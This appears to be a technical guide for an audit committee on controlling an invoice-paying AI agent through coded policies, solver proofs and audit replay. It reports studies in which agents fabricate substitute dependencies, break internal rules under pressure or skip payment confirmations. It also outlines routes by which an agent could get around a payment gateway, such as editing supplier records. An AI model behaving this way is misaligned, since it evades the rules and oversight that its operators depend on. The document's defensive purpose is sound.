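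If so, giving the agent an acceptable way to stop should help. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Agents were told to set up software when setup was impossible. With no mitigation, each of the two models tested cheated by replacing a component in all 16 of its runs. With a general policy, an explicit rule against such replacements and a way to report the problem, one model cheated in 2 of 16 runs and the other in none. With the same rule but no way to report the problem, they cheated in 14 and 3 runs respectively. The invoice company's sentence both restricts the agent and gives it somewhere to send the invoice.

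### Payments and personal data

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests situations closer to payments than code comments are. It simulates seven organisations with staff, procedures and work tools, and includes 97 scenarios in which the agent can finish its job only by breaking a rule. In one, the finance procedure requires two signatures and the payment tool shows that one is missing. Others involve data that may not leave the organisation. A program scored each run by whether the protected item had changed.

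Twelve open models, whose developers publish the parameters, broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document and in 4.7% when the user stated it in the request. These rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5% when the harness pressed the agent to keep going until the job was done, as many commercial set-ups do. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the agent had seen the rule's text before it first used a work tool. A company should therefore not rely on a procedures manual that its agent can look up. The experiment did not test putting the rule in the system prompt.

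Under pressure, the rate of document rule violations ranged from 1.0% for the best model to 89.7% for the worst. Even the 1.0% rate, if it carried over, would be too high for the invoice company, because a single invoice of this kind would bring a 1 in 100 risk, ten times the 1 in 1,000 that the top claim permits for the whole quarter. However, the test conditions are harsher than those in most offices, since every scenario with a rule forces a conflict, approvers never answer, and the agent cannot message a colleague.

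Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, found much better behaviour in an ordinary payment workflow, where the agent should ask the user to confirm before paying. They tested 18 models in 90,000 runs, a quarter of them payments. Eight models never skipped the confirmation and ten sometimes did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed every payment, so a check on whether payments succeeded would have found nothing wrong, but it scored 99.96% for following the workflow. Skipping the confirmation lowers a run's score by about 11 points, which implies that GPT-4.1 skipped it four or five times in 1,250 payments.

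There is less evidence on personal data. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranging care for patients read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs but still often broke it. Some submitted requests to release medical records before confirming what the patient had agreed to share.

### What a committee may infer

The text of an instruction proves what the company intended and told the agent, but not that the agent complies. The sentence about bank details is in the prompt whether or not the agent obeys it, so as evidence of compliance it scores zero on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure. The company should still keep the sentence in the prompt, because instructions can change behaviour, and include it in the configuration record.

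The committee would need a measured compliance rate for that rule in that configuration before it could count the instruction as a control. The test invoices should include some where the agent can follow the rule only by leaving the task unfinished, because agents in these studies did worst in those cases. A rate measured on another company's agent or before a change of model is not a substitute.

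Where a single breach could do serious harm, enforcing the rule outside the agent is safer, and Yang and colleagues recommend this for bans and human approvals. A program can compare the account number on each payment with the previous one and block the payment if they differ, provided the code expresses the approved rule. For a rule that adds a step, such as recording a purchase order number, a program can check the result and send the work back if the check fails. It should compare the number with the company's own records, because an agent may complete the step with wrong information. Some of the agents that Yang and colleagues told to disclose their use of AI named the wrong company's model.

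That leaves instructions that nobody has measured and no program enforces, such as the one to be cautious with unusual invoices. The committee should assume they have no effect and ask whether the company would still expect to lose less than £20,000 in the quarter.

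## Checking that the code says what the approved rule says

Once the invoice company enforces a rule in code that every payment passes through, the committee has to ask whether that code matches the rule the board approved. Whether the agent would have obeyed the rule no longer matters much. The company's assurance case uses the name "right rule" for the claim that the code matches the approved rule. This claim is false for the payment limit because the code does not account for split payments.

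### Which rules can become code

Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose four questions for deciding where a requirement belongs, which they call the ODTA test, after observability, decidability, timeliness and attestability. (Their paper has the same title, *Beyond Task Success*, as the payment study by Huang, Chua and Wang.) The table applies the test to a payment limit and to a much vaguer rule.

| Question | "Payments above £10,000 need a second approval" | "Treat suppliers fairly" |
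|---|---|---|
| Observable: can software see the event before or as it happens? | Yes. The tool call contains the amount. | Partly. Unfairness may appear only across many payments. |
| Decidable: is the rule precise enough to compute? | Yes. | No. Reasonable people disagree about what is fair. |
| Timely: can a control step in early enough without defeating the task? | Yes. It runs before the bank receives anything. | Rarely. |
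| Attestable: can someone reconstruct afterwards whether the rule held? | Yes, from the payment and approval logs. | Partly, by auditing payment times and disputes. |

A rule that passes the first three questions is a candidate for a coded control. If it fails one of them but is attestable, Koch and Wellbrock would rely on audit. People handle rules that depend on contested values. If software can neither detect the event nor reconstruct it later, the designers must address the risk before release, for instance by choosing a different architecture or vendor.

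Koch's layered translation method includes a similar test as one of its five steps. The company states its objective, rewrites it as the seven-item control described earlier, scores how well the control suits run-time enforcement, assigns it to a layer (governance, design, run time or later assurance), and names the evidence and the owner. For his purchasing agent, a rule to buy only from approved vendors scores as high as the €5,000 approval rule. Restricting the agent to the systems it needs scores nearly as well, but Koch would first limit the agent's credentials at the design stage. Keeping every action attributable and replayable spans two layers, because software must record each action as it happens and a person reviews the record later.

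Both frameworks are proposals without supporting experiments, and nobody has yet checked whether two people who apply the ODTA questions to the same rule reach the same answer.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for test agents in customer service, cars and medical records, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a tool call's contents with a database. The other 33 concerned the agent's manner, inventing facts, following a sequence of steps, or terms that take common sense to interpret. The share may well be lower at an ordinary company, because only seven of the 80 benchmarks the team reviewed had rules precise enough to verify, and a model wrote the medical rules.

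Rewording can make a vague rule enforceable. For the rule that an agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The invoice company could replace "treat suppliers fairly" with "pay every valid invoice within 30 days". Code can check that, but an agent could pay favoured suppliers on day 1 and everyone else on day 30 and still comply. The committee should approve the narrower wording as a new rule and keep an audit for the original.

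Some controls are only partly code. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. A program can check two of them exactly, but the third depends on whether a message contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can decide. A committee should ask whether any condition in a control described as code depends on a model's judgment.

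### Two payments of £6,000

Suppose a supplier bills £12,000 of work as two invoices for £6,000. The control compares each invoice with £10,000 and allows both, so the supplier receives £12,000 without a second person checking the payments. The code has no bug in the usual sense, because it does what the engineer intended. A fraudster could exploit the gap on purpose, an honest supplier could trigger it by accident, and a later model might find it without any prompting.

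The engineer can't fix this alone, because the board's sentence has a gap too. It sets no period. Taken literally, a supplier that has received £10,000 since the company was founded needs a second approval for every payment from then on. The board has to choose a period, and if it chooses 30 days the rule might become:

> The agent may not pay a supplier without a second person's approval if the payment would take that supplier's total for the past 30 days above £10,000.

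The control then needs the supplier's history as well as the amount:

```
when the agent requests a payment:
    recent = everything paid, or on its way, to this supplier
             in the past 30 days, in pounds
    if recent is unavailable:
        refer the payment to a second person
    otherwise, if recent + payment.amount > £10,000:
        refer the payment to a second person
    otherwise:
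        allow the payment
```

The board should see the consequences of the new rule before agreeing to it. A supplier could receive £10,000 on each of 1 January, 31 January and 2 March, for a total of £30,000 in the quarter, without a second approval. The top claim of the assurance case puts the limit at £10,000 for the whole quarter, so the company must either change that claim or lengthen the period. The new rule is also stricter than the old one for regular suppliers. A haulier that bills £9,000 a week would need approval for every payment after the first. Koch and Wellbrock call such controls over-binding and warn about them, giving the example of a block on unlisted vendors that also stops a legitimate emergency purchase.

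### Examples that a committee can approve

The corrected code is still short, but "on its way" and "this supplier" depend on decisions that a director would struggle to find in a real program. The company can put those decisions into a table of examples and ask the committee to approve the last column.

| Case | Earlier payments to the supplier | New request | Original code | Approved decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
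| Ordinary invoice | None | £8,400 | Allow | Allow |
| Exactly at the limit | None | £10,000.00 | Allow | Allow |
| A penny over | None | £10,000.01 | Refer | Refer |
| Invoice in two parts | £6,000 yesterday | £6,000 | Allow | Refer |
| Invoice in three parts | £4,000 twice this week | £4,000 | Allow | Refer |
| Both parts at once | £6,000 requested a second ago, not yet sent | £6,000 | Allow | Refer |
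| Older payment | £6,000 exactly 30 days ago | £6,000 | Allow | Allow |
| Small bill after a large one | £14,200 last week, with approval | £50 | Allow | Refer |
| Supplier on the books twice | £6,000 yesterday under its other name | £6,000 | Allow | Refer |
| History unavailable | Unknown | £500 | Allow | Refer |

A director can disagree with any row without reading code. Someone may well object to requiring a second approval for a £50 bill, and then the rule needs an exception and the table needs another row. Engineers can then turn each row into an automated test and run it whenever the control changes.

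Only six of the rows can provide evidence that the engineer has closed the gap, because those six would fail if the old code were still running. The old and new code give the same results on the other four.

No table can cover every case. A program that adds the new payment to only the last two payments would pass all ten rows and still allow four payments of £3,000. Internal audit can make such a program less likely to pass by keeping extra rows that the engineers have not seen, but ruling out all such programs requires a proof about the code. The committee should approve the sentence together with the table, because the sentence covers cases the table leaves out.

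### Having a model write the code

A company may have hundreds of rules, and translating them by hand is slow. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have a language model do it. Their system writes rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, in five steps:

1. An ordinary program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, a list of the actions and data fields that rules may mention.
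2. A model, the generator, reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents, and writes candidate rules.
3. A "hard critic", which is ordinary software, looks for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
4. A "soft critic", which is another model, grades whether the rules match the prose.
5. The critics' objections go back to the generator, which revises the rules until they pass.

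Only the fourth step concerns meaning, and it amounts to one model's opinion of another model's work.

Mondl and colleagues tried the system on 88 rules that Hong's team had generated for a medical records agent, and ran recordings of the agent's past actions through the resulting Cedar code. Hong's team had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. In 300 ordinary runs with those hand-coded controls in place, the Cedar rules still blocked 55.7%, which Mondl and colleagues attribute to wider coverage of the policy. But the rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, so they may be too strict. Nobody compared the decisions with a correct policy. The researchers also had a model copy some of the rules from the Hong team's software instead of deriving them from the prose.

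The published code is more informative than the block rates. Under the written policy, the agent may retrieve only what it needs. In Cedar this became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once, with a code comment labeling the number a heuristic. The number may be sensible, but it isn't in the policy that a committee would have approved. The base rule also allows everything that no other rule forbids, so the agent can violate any requirement that was left out of the code.

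Cedar also stores nothing between decisions. Mondl and colleagues use a separate program to work out facts about the session, such as whether the agent has switched to a different patient, and pass them to Cedar as true-or-false values. The corrected payment rule would need the same arrangement. Its Cedar text might contain only an instruction to refer a payment when a field called `total_exceeded` is true, with the arithmetic in another file.

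If that separate program supplies nothing, the rule that requires confirmation before a write blocks the agent, but the rule against switching patients has no effect, so the agent could open a second patient's record. The rules behave differently because of where a negation sign is placed in the code.

### Measured accuracy, and the errors that survive

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that translates prose into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. The system first decides whether a sentence is an access rule. It then extracts six parts (the decision, who acts, the action, the resource, any condition and the purpose) and checks them against the organisation's vocabulary. A model writes the code, and other software checks the code's style and compiles it. The system also generates test requests, some that the code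 should allow and some that it should deny.

The system accepted 389 of 485 statements and produced code that compiled for 371 of those 389. Of the 371 compiled policies, 82.2% passed a test with a request they should allow, and 98.9% passed a test with one they should deny. But the code and the tests come from the same six extracted parts. If the extraction drops "in the past 30 days", both will ignore the period. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge the risk of correlated errors and plan to generate the tests independently.

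Their follow-up, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), compares an improved version against a single prompt to the same model. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires the new policy to allow exactly the same requests as a reference policy.

| Test | Standard for success | Single prompt | Full system |
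|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, all 372 statements | Compiles and passes style check and generated tests | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, the 77 statements for which both methods produced code | Same | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| AutoCedar, 200 cases | Allows exactly the same requests as the reference | 66.0% | 89.0% |

The first row mostly reflects how often each method produced any code, so the second is a fairer comparison of quality. Even at the best rates, roughly one rule in ten would be wrong or missing. In the AutoCedar test, 19 of the 197 policies the system completed differed from the reference.

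Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list four kinds of error that compile without complaint:

- The prose forbids something, but the code contains no active rule against it.
- A qualifier such as "for their team" disappears, so the rule covers more than it should.
- One person becomes a whole role, so that "the assigned nurse" turns into any nurse.
- The code returns no answer when it should refuse, and the surrounding software may treat that as permission.

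The third kind would be serious for the invoice company, because "a second person" could become anyone with the role of approver, including the employee who submitted the invoice. The improved system has special checks for phrases about ownership and status, such as "their own records" or "pending", but not yet for conditions about time.

Other systems show the same gap between valid code and correct code. In *Reparo* (2026), which covered 228 software projects, automatic repair made nearly every generated policy valid, but agreement with independently generated tests still fell as decisions combined more conditions. This is relevant to the corrected payment rule, which combines more conditions than the one it replaces. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) limits the model to filling in a small template, and a fixed program then writes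 the policy. The paper gives an example of an error that format checks miss, in which a sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier but the rule opens the whole record.

AutoCedar comes closest to what a committee needs, because a reviewer approves the meaning of the requirements before any policy is written. The system divides the requirements into small conditions and shows each one in plain English beside its source sentence. It then uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis software checks it against those boundaries and returns a specific request whenever the policy violates them. The reviewer can be a person or another model, but the invoice company should require a person. The method is weaker for rules that depend on counts or totals. For a rate limit, AutoCedar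 checks only that the condition names a counter and a threshold, so a 30-day total that is calculated incorrectly might pass this check.

### Whether people can read the result

If one rule in ten may be wrong, someone has to find the errors. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) tested how well people can do this. Its 41 participants reviewed access policies for cloud storage, first from the raw code and then with PolicySummarizer, a tool that displays what a policy allows. In one task, they audited a policy with one broad permission hidden among several narrow ones. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same access.

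| Task | Correct from raw code | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61.0% | 100% |
| Give an example of access outside the reports folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Identify the access that a change added | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Identify the access that a change removed | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The average time fell from 147 to 108 seconds for the audit and from 186 to 106 seconds for the comparison. Participants always saw the raw code first, so familiarity probably explains some of the time saved. The researchers estimated that practice alone would not explain the gains in accuracy, except on the second task, where the gain was not statistically significant. The study used only two scenarios.

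The participants were graduate students and current or former software engineers with moderate experience of this kind of policy. Most could not tell from the code that a change had removed nothing. Committee members would probably do worse, and the summary might help them less, because it is a pattern such as `mp3s/A1/.*mp3`.

No published study appears to have tested whether people who don't program can tell if policy code matches a written rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly because they expect non-technical users can check it, and Mondl and colleagues describe Cedar as easy for non-specialists to read, but neither team tested this. The nearest evidence is *PolicyPad* (2025), whose researchers spent 15 weeks with OpenAI watching domain experts draft rules for how a model should answer questions about mental health. The experts sorted example questions into categories, then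 wrote rules and voted on them. This gives some support for working from examples, as the payment table does, but the experts wrote prose and had no code to check.

### Summaries computed from the code

A model's plain-English explanation of a control may be unreliable evidence for the committee. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers also tested models' explanations of 587 cloud policies. Each model explained a policy, then predicted whether the policy would allow or deny each of 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models gave consistent explanations but predicted only 59% to 68% of the decisions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

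A summary does little to distinguish correct code from faulty code, because a model can describe both equally convincingly. Better models would not remove this weakness. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) reports accuracy of 90% to 99% for two sets of summaries meant for business readers, but another model graded them. The lower score came from a set of only three rules, two of which the summary had wrongly merged.

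PolicySummarizer works in the other direction. A fixed procedure converts the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows, and derives a pattern from it. The pattern can run to thousands of characters, so a model shortens it. The tool then measures how far the two versions agree:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of requests that match the computed pattern and $B$ the set that match the model's shorter one. If $J$ falls below a threshold the user sets, the tool displays the computed pattern instead. Suppose the code allows payments of £1 to £10,000 in whole pounds, and the shorter pattern allows payments up to £10,500. Then $J$ is 10,000/10,500, or about 0.95, although the £500 difference is what the committee cares about. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers therefore recommend a threshold of 1 for high-stakes reviews. Even at that threshold, the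 comparison covers only requests up to a fixed length.

An auditor can repeat the computation and get the same pattern, so the pattern is much better evidence than a model's description. The company can check the payment rule more simply by running the control on every row of the approved table and printing the actual decision beside the approved one. A director then only has to look for rows where the two differ. The run should include the program that adds up each supplier's payments, because a test that uses correct totals entered by hand would miss an error in that program's addition.

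## Proof and exhaustive analysis of the control code

The payment table has ten rows, but a supplier's 30-day total and a new payment, each between £0 and £20,000 in whole pounds, give about 400 million combinations. For some policy languages, software can answer a question about every possible request at once by treating the policy as a formula instead of running it.

### How a solver covers every request

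A policy in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid applies. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain that they left features such as general loops out of the language so that software could translate any valid policy into a logical formula.

The formula has unknowns in place of a real request's supplier and amount. An engineer uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether the policy allows any request that a stated property rules out. The solver either returns such a request or proves that none exists. It doesn't need to try each value. For example, it can derive from the two conditions alone that no payment is both at most £100 and above £10,000.

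*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the current version of the analysis. On a set of example applications, the analysis took less than 20 milliseconds to prepare each question and less than 40 to solve it, and it found possible mistakes in three of eight policies. This is fast enough for a company to repeat the analysis after every policy change.

### Comparing two versions of the payment policy

Suppose the committee decides that small bills should not need a second approval. Version 1 of the policy, with amounts in whole pounds for brevity, is:

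```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when {
    resource.on_books &&
    context.recent + context.amount <= 10000
};
```

Here `resource` is the supplier, and `recent` is the supplier's total for the past 30 days, which a separate program calculates. If Cedar refuses a payment, the harness refers it to a second person. For version 2, an engineer adds one rule:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
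when { context.amount <= 100 };
```

The engineer asks whether version 2 allows any request that version 1 refused. The solver might return this counterexample:

```
supplier on the books:   no
recent total:            £0
new payment:             £60
version 1:               refuse
version 2:               allow
```

The new rule leaves out the check that the supplier is on the company's books, so anyone could send the agent an invoice for £60 and be paid. A director can see the problem from this example without reading the policy. A comparison on last year's invoices would have missed it if no unknown supplier had sent a small bill.

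A solver returns one counterexample out of many, and it may not be the most worrying. It could have returned a £50 bill from a supplier that received £14,200 last week. The committee wanted that bill to be allowed, so a reviewer who stopped there would have missed the fault. The engineer should therefore exclude the intended change by asking for any newly allowed request *other than* a payment of up to £100 to a supplier on the books. The solver can then return only unintended changes.

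AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a demonstration tool that labels a new version of a policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable. In its example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three that together look equivalent to the original, and the tool shows that owners can no longer view their own private photos. The label alone would not reveal the fault in the payment policy, because version 2 is "more permissive" with or without it.

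### A refusal that a new permission cannot lift

Version 1 was easy to weaken because it had no forbid rule. It refused large payments only because no permit covered them, and a new permit could change that. A committee would prefer a stronger property, that nobody can reverse a refusal by adding a permission. Cedar guarantees this for any refusal that comes from a forbid rule, as Cutler and colleagues proved. The argument is short:

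1. Cedar allows a request only if no forbid applies to it.
2. Suppose a forbid applies to a certain payment, so Cedar refuses it.
3. Someone adds a permit. Whether the forbid applies depends on its own text, the request and the stored facts, and the new permit changes none of them.
4. The forbid still applies, so Cedar still refuses the payment.

The company should therefore write the limit as a forbid:

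```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.on_books };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.recent + context.amount > 10000 };
```

An engineer can now exempt small bills from the limit only by editing or deleting the forbid rule, and the company can require the committee's approval for either change. The check that a supplier is on the books would need its own forbid rule.

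### Missing facts

A missing fact can disable this forbid rule, as it did the medical agent's rule against switching patients. Suppose the program that calculates totals is down and supplies no value for `recent`. Cedar applies a rule only if it evaluates to true, and it cannot evaluate the forbid rule without `recent`, so the rule has no effect. The permit rule still applies, and a payment of £50,000 goes through. Version 1 would have refused the payment, because the missing total would have disabled its permit rule.

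The company needs a guarantee that removing evidence cannot create a permission. If Cedar refuses a request, it must also refuse the same request with any fact missing. Cedar doesn't guarantee this for every policy, but it holds if policy writers follow two conventions. A permit must apply only when every fact it mentions is present, and a forbid must apply whenever any fact it mentions is missing.

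To see why, take a request that Cedar refuses and remove one fact.

- Suppose a forbid applied. If it mentions the removed fact, it applies because the fact is missing. If it doesn't, the removal makes no difference to it. Cedar still refuses.
- Suppose instead that no permit applied. A permit that mentions the removed fact can't apply without it, and the removal makes no difference to the others. There is still no permit, so Cedar still refuses.

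The conventions affect which facts a company stores. A rule that forbids payments to suppliers with a fraud flag breaks them, because someone could delete the flag and open the way to a payment. A rule that forbids payments unless the supplier has a completed fraud check keeps to them. The payment limit becomes:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless {
    context has recent && context has amount &&
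    context.recent + context.amount <= 10000
};
```

This version refuses the payment if the total is missing. But a solver could still find a single payment above £10,000 that the policy allows. One counterexample has a recent total of minus £5,000, perhaps after a refund from the supplier, and a new payment of £12,000. Another has a recent total of £1 and a new payment of £9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest whole number Cedar can store. Adding them produces an error, which disables the forbid again. Few people would think to put either case in a table of examples. The engineer can exclude both cases by requiring both the total and the payment to be between £0 and £10,000 before the policy adds them.

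The harness can provide a second defence. Cedar returns its decision with a list of any rules it could not evaluate, so the harness can refuse every payment for which that list is not empty. Mondl and colleagues designed their harness to block the agent whenever the policy engine encounters an error. An auditor should check that such a design also blocks the agent when the engine works normally and returns "allow" but could not evaluate one of the rules.

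### From one request to a month of payments

The solver examines one request at a time, but the board's rule concerns a total over 30 days, so the result for single requests has to be extended to the total. In any 30-day period, when the last payment without a second approval went out, `recent` included every earlier payment in the period. The policy allowed that last payment only because it and `recent` added up to £10,000 or less. All the unapproved payments in the period therefore come to at most £10,000.

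This argument fails if the committee exempts bills of up to £100. The agent could then pay a supplier £14,200 in 142 payments of £100, and the solver would find nothing except the exemption the committee had approved. The committee should also limit the total of exempt payments.

### What AWS has proved about Cedar

A solver's answer is useful only if the formula has the same meaning as the policy. AWS modelled Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for software to check. Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that the translation into formulas was correct, and Torlak describes machine-checked proofs. They show that the analysis misses no violation and raises no false alarms, as long as the solver works correctly. Not every part of the system has the same support:

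| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| The way Cedar combines permits and forbids | Proof in Lean |
| Translation of a policy into a formula | Proof in Lean |
| Conversion of the solver's output into a realistic request | Proof in Lean |
| The solver | Trust |
| The engine that makes decisions in live systems | Comparison with the Lean model on random inputs |

The comparison on random inputs is thorough, but it is still testing. It had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. The residual risk seems small compared with the risk that the company's own policy is wrong.

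### The falling cost of proof

Cedar is easy to analyse because it is limited. The programs around it, such as the one that calculates each supplier's total, are written in ordinary programming languages, and proving such programs correct has taken a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

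Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues describe the method in *Pre-QED* (2026). Many open-source projects maintain small test programs that feed random data into a library to try to make it crash. The system compiles the library and a test program together and generates the statement that the compiled program never crashes. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and an independent program checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library first, so the proof applies to the repaired version.

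The proofs cover 239 such test programs. They show that each compiled program, given any input smaller than 64 megabytes, finishes normally without using memory invalidly or failing the checks written into it. This holds for programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a processor design that few business servers use. It also depends on the accuracy of the formal models of the processor and of Linux.

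The fall in cost is large, but the seL4 proof established much more. It showed that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. A test program often uses a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues built a small library with a function that reads data in pieces. Their test program reads once, and a proof that it never crashes would be correct. But a user with 64 bytes of data who reads 40 bytes twice will read 16 bytes past the end. The researchers want test programs that generate every permitted sequence of calls. Such programs are harder to verify, so the researchers have published some for 29 libraries as a challenge.

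For the invoice company, a proof that the totals program never crashes would be weak evidence, because a program that always returned £0 could also be proved never to crash. The engineer would have to add a check to the test program, for example that the total equals the sum of the ledger entries, and the proof would then cover that too.

### Whether the property is right and the facts are true

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in what people choose to prove matter more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells verification, describes a model that had to formalise a deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement covers no cases and the false claim becomes provable.

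The same could happen with a payment policy. An engineer might use the solver to check whether any supplier with the status "active" can receive too much, but the accounting system labels such suppliers "live". The solver would find no counterexample, because the query covers no real supplier. The engineer can detect this mistake by deleting the forbid rule and running the query again. If the solver still finds no counterexample, the query is faulty.

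Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a public dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, reported that the specification for part of Cryspen's verified encryption code contained a wrong rounding constant. Proofs that the code matched this specification would not have revealed the error. People still have to judge whether a property matches the board's rule, as they did for the code itself.

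The solver also assumes that every fact in a request is true. If the control misreads an amount written in German number format, a correct policy will still apply the limit to the wrong number. If the agent can edit supplier records, it can add a fraudster as a supplier and then make payments that comply with the policy. For each fact in the policy, the company should document which system supplies it and who can change it. The agent should not be able to change any of these facts.

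Faults often lie just outside the proved code. The blog kirancodes.me describes a file compression program with proofs for compression and decompression but none for the module that opens archives. That module took a size from an untrusted file and used it without checking it. The program that reads amounts from suppliers' invoices also takes values from untrusted documents, so it should get at least as much testing as the policy.

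### Evidence that no other route exists

The claim of complete mediation needs evidence about the company's systems, which no analysis of the policy can supply.

The strongest evidence that an agent cannot bypass a control comes from who holds the credentials. The company can put the control in a gateway, a program that checks each payment against the policy before sending it, and give the bank login only to the gateway. The bank then rejects any attempt by the agent to connect directly. An auditor can check who has access to the stored login and ask the bank for a list of every active login on the account. The bank's list is better evidence than the company's own because it would include logins the company has lost track of, such as one an engineer created during a migration.

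The company also needs an inventory of the routes by which money can leave the account, and it should start from the account instead of the agent's tools. It can list every route, such as single transfers, uploaded payment files, direct debits and cards, and record who or what can use each one. An agent that can't reach the bank might still have an indirect route, such as editing the file of payments that another program uploads each night or changing a supplier's account number before the gateway sends an approved payment. The list should also include any tool that runs scripts, along with everything its scripts can reach, and any access to the policy itself.

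Finally, auditors can use the agent's own access to attempt a small payment by each route that should be closed, and keep the refusals as evidence. A refusal is weak evidence if the call would have failed anyway, for example because an account name was misspelled, so the auditors should repeat the same call with the gateway's credentials and confirm that it succeeds. They can also match every payment on the bank statement to a decision in the gateway's log. A payment with no matching decision means that a route is missing from the inventory or that the log is incomplete.

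## Evidence that can be run again at the audit

An auditor who matches a payment on the bank statement to an entry in the gateway's log knows that the control made a decision, but not whether the decision followed the rule. The most direct way to find out is to run the decision again. Engineers use the word "replay" for at least four procedures, each of which checks something different.

| Procedure | What the company must store | What should match exactly | Audit question |
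|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution: run today's control code on stored inputs | The inputs to past decisions | Every decision that no approved change affects | Does the control still work as the committee approved? |
| Historical replay: run the old code and rules on the old facts | The inputs, the rules, the control program and the time of the decision | The decision and the rule that produced it | Did the control follow the rule in force that day? |
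| Model rerun: ask the model again, with recorded tool results | Everything the model received, and its version | Only the recorded results, not the model's answer | How often would the agent make the same request? |
| Live repeat: do the whole task again on live systems | The task | Nothing | Does the agent cope with conditions today? |

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, insist on separating re-execution from historical replay. Suppose that on 5 April 2027 the board lengthens the period over which the payment limit adds up a supplier's payments from 30 to 90 days. Re-execution will then refer some March payments that the agent made without a second approval, although they complied with the rule in March. Re-execution can also hide errors, which is worse. If an engineer repaired a fault in the control in April, re-execution will give the right answer for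 March payments that the faulty code got wrong, and an auditor who relies on it will miss them.

### An engine designed to repeat its decisions

VeriWeave, the policy engine that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built, supports both procedures. Each request to it has seven parts: who is acting, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the supporting evidence and the time. The engine finds the rules that match and decides as follows:

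```
if any matching rule denies the action:
    deny
otherwise, if a matching rule requires review,
           or required evidence is missing or rejected,
           or no rule matches at all:
    send to a person for review
otherwise:
    allow
```

A denial always overrides a permission, whatever the order of the rules, as in Cedar. The request includes the time because a document that was current in March may have expired by the audit, so an auditor who uses today's date could get a different decision from the same code.

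A small statistical model scores each evidence document on features such as its source, its signature and whether it is current, and the engine rejects documents that score below a threshold. Nothing in this check is random, so running it again gives the same results, but only if the company has kept the model's parameters and the threshold.

VeriWeave returns a hash of its rule set with every decision. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. An auditor can calculate the hash of the archived March rules and compare it with the hash in the decision record. The hash only identifies the rules, so the company must also keep their text. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would also store the code version, the container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), the random seeds and a description of the hardware.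 With identical inputs, rules and settings, the engine should return the same decision and reasons, though record numbers and clock times may differ.

The researchers tested the VeriWeave engine on GovernBench, 60,000 synthetic cases they generated in 30 batches of 2,000. Some cases contained forged signatures, outdated evidence or a request to use an older policy. VeriWeave decided 98.88% of the cases correctly and never allowed an action that needed review or denial. However, the researchers acknowledge that the answer key encodes the same rules the engine enforces. The score is therefore good evidence that the code does what its designers intended, but it gives almost no support for their choice of rules.

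Removing one part of the engine at a time gave better evidence of what each part contributes. The engine wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases without the evidence checks, and 6.7% without the part that ties each decision to the right policy version and time.

### Where a language model agreed with people more often

A separate test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled each scenario "allow", "review" or "deny" without seeing any system's answers, and they agreed on all 150. The researchers compared these labels with the decisions of the language model Gemma 4 31B, from Google, and three deterministic engines: VeriWeave, Open Policy Agent and Cedar.

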